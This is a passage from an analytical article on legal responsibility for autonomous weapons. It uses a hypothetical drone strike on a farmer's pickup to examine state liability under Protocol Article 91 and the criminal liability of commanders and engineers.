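*Humanity in War*, an article in support of meaningful human control, reports doubts that users can always comply with humanitarian law if no human is involved. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, finds that autonomous weapons have difficulty telling fighters from civilians in complex surroundings. Neither point shows that all such weapons should be banned. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" attitude to regulation and calls for a more nuanced debate.

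The example of the farmer's pickup shows where the two sides disagree. Under existing law, the commander had to do what was feasible to verify the target. If there was a video link, that probably meant watching it, and a person might have noticed the pipes. If the enemy had jammed the link, the commander could only have decided beforehand whether to launch, and the law sets no numerical limit on uncertainty.

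A rule on human control could have limited the flight to a stretch of road that the army had just observed. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature would have gone further. A pickup is not military by nature, even with rockets in the back, so the army could not have used the drone against pickups, however well the software recognised them.

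Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs recalls that the UN Secretary-General urged states in 2023 to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. But Ziegler reports from Geneva that the November 2026 meeting ended without agreement on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### Who answers for the harm?

A state and a commander are responsible under different bodies of law, and either can be responsible without the other. The journal's editors listed the relationship between these two kinds of responsibility among the topics for the second issue of 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Enforcement of International Humanitarian Law Beyond the Battlefield* (2026). No article on state responsibility for autonomous weapons has been found in the journal's issues since 2014.

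#### The state

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier meant to kill the farmer. The state also can't avoid responsibility by blaming the manufacturer for the update, because its own forces put the drone into use.

There must still be a violation, and a civilian's death doesn't prove one. The farmer's family could point to the missing review, if retraining counts as making a new weapon, or to precautions the commander could have taken but didn't. If the army tested the update properly and took every feasible precaution, the state may owe nothing under this rule. The same is true when a pilot makes a reasonable mistake, so autonomy did not create this gap, though it may make it harder to decide which mistakes are reasonable.

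#### The commander

The statute of the International Criminal Court requires both intent and knowledge for criminal liability, unless it provides otherwise. For example, a commander who believed a drone would hit a rocket carrier did not intend to kill the farmer it killed instead.

The discussion of criminal law at the Viadrina conference separated a person's link to the harm from their state of mind. A person who hands the decision to a machine is linked to everything the machine then does, which could help a prosecutor, but intent is still hard to prove. Singer and Neugebauer place the difficulty at the border between *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it, and recklessness, in which a person knowingly takes an unjustified risk. A commander who has heard that a drone sometimes misidentifies trucks is close to that border.

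*Command responsibility* is a separate ground of liability for superiors who knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A drone can't commit a crime, so this ground is of little use unless a human subordinate committed one. Ulgen argues that commanders also fail in their duty to prevent violations if they order the use of a weapon known to be unable to distinguish civilians reliably. However, not every such failure is a crime.

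Ulgen would also count as subordinates the designers, engineers, programmers and manufacturers who create and maintain a weapon. This fits the fact that the decisive change to the drone happened in an office. But a commander at the front has no authority over a company's engineers, and an engineer who mislabels a picture of a truck by mistake has not committed a war crime. The proposal makes more sense for the officials who run the weapons programme, but only if someone below them acted criminally.

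*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, a 2025 commentary from the American Society of International Law, says that existing rules on state and individual responsibility would apply to any unlawful use of these weapons. *Humanity in War* warns that criminal law was not designed for such machines, and that either nobody will be held responsible or the wrong person will. Both can be right, since a rule may apply to a case and still leave nobody guilty. In the example, the soldier who launched the drone without knowing about the update is the easiest person to blame but had the least influence on what it hit.

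The outcome depends heavily on the facts:

| What happened before the strike | The state | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the update, and the commander didn't know of it | In breach of Article 36, if retraining makes the weapon new | Probably no crime, for lack of intent or knowledge |
| A review found frequent confusion with farm trucks, and the commander knew this but launched over farmland | Very probably responsible | Possibly guilty, depending on how far the court's idea of intent extends |
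| A review found few errors, and the commander took all feasible precautions | Possibly no violation | No crime |

The editors' interest in AI and evidence has practical importance here, because to establish which of these things happened, a court would need the review file, the images used in training, the version of the software on board and a record of what the commander knew. The army and the manufacturer hold nearly all of this, and Article 36 does not oblige either of them to publish it.
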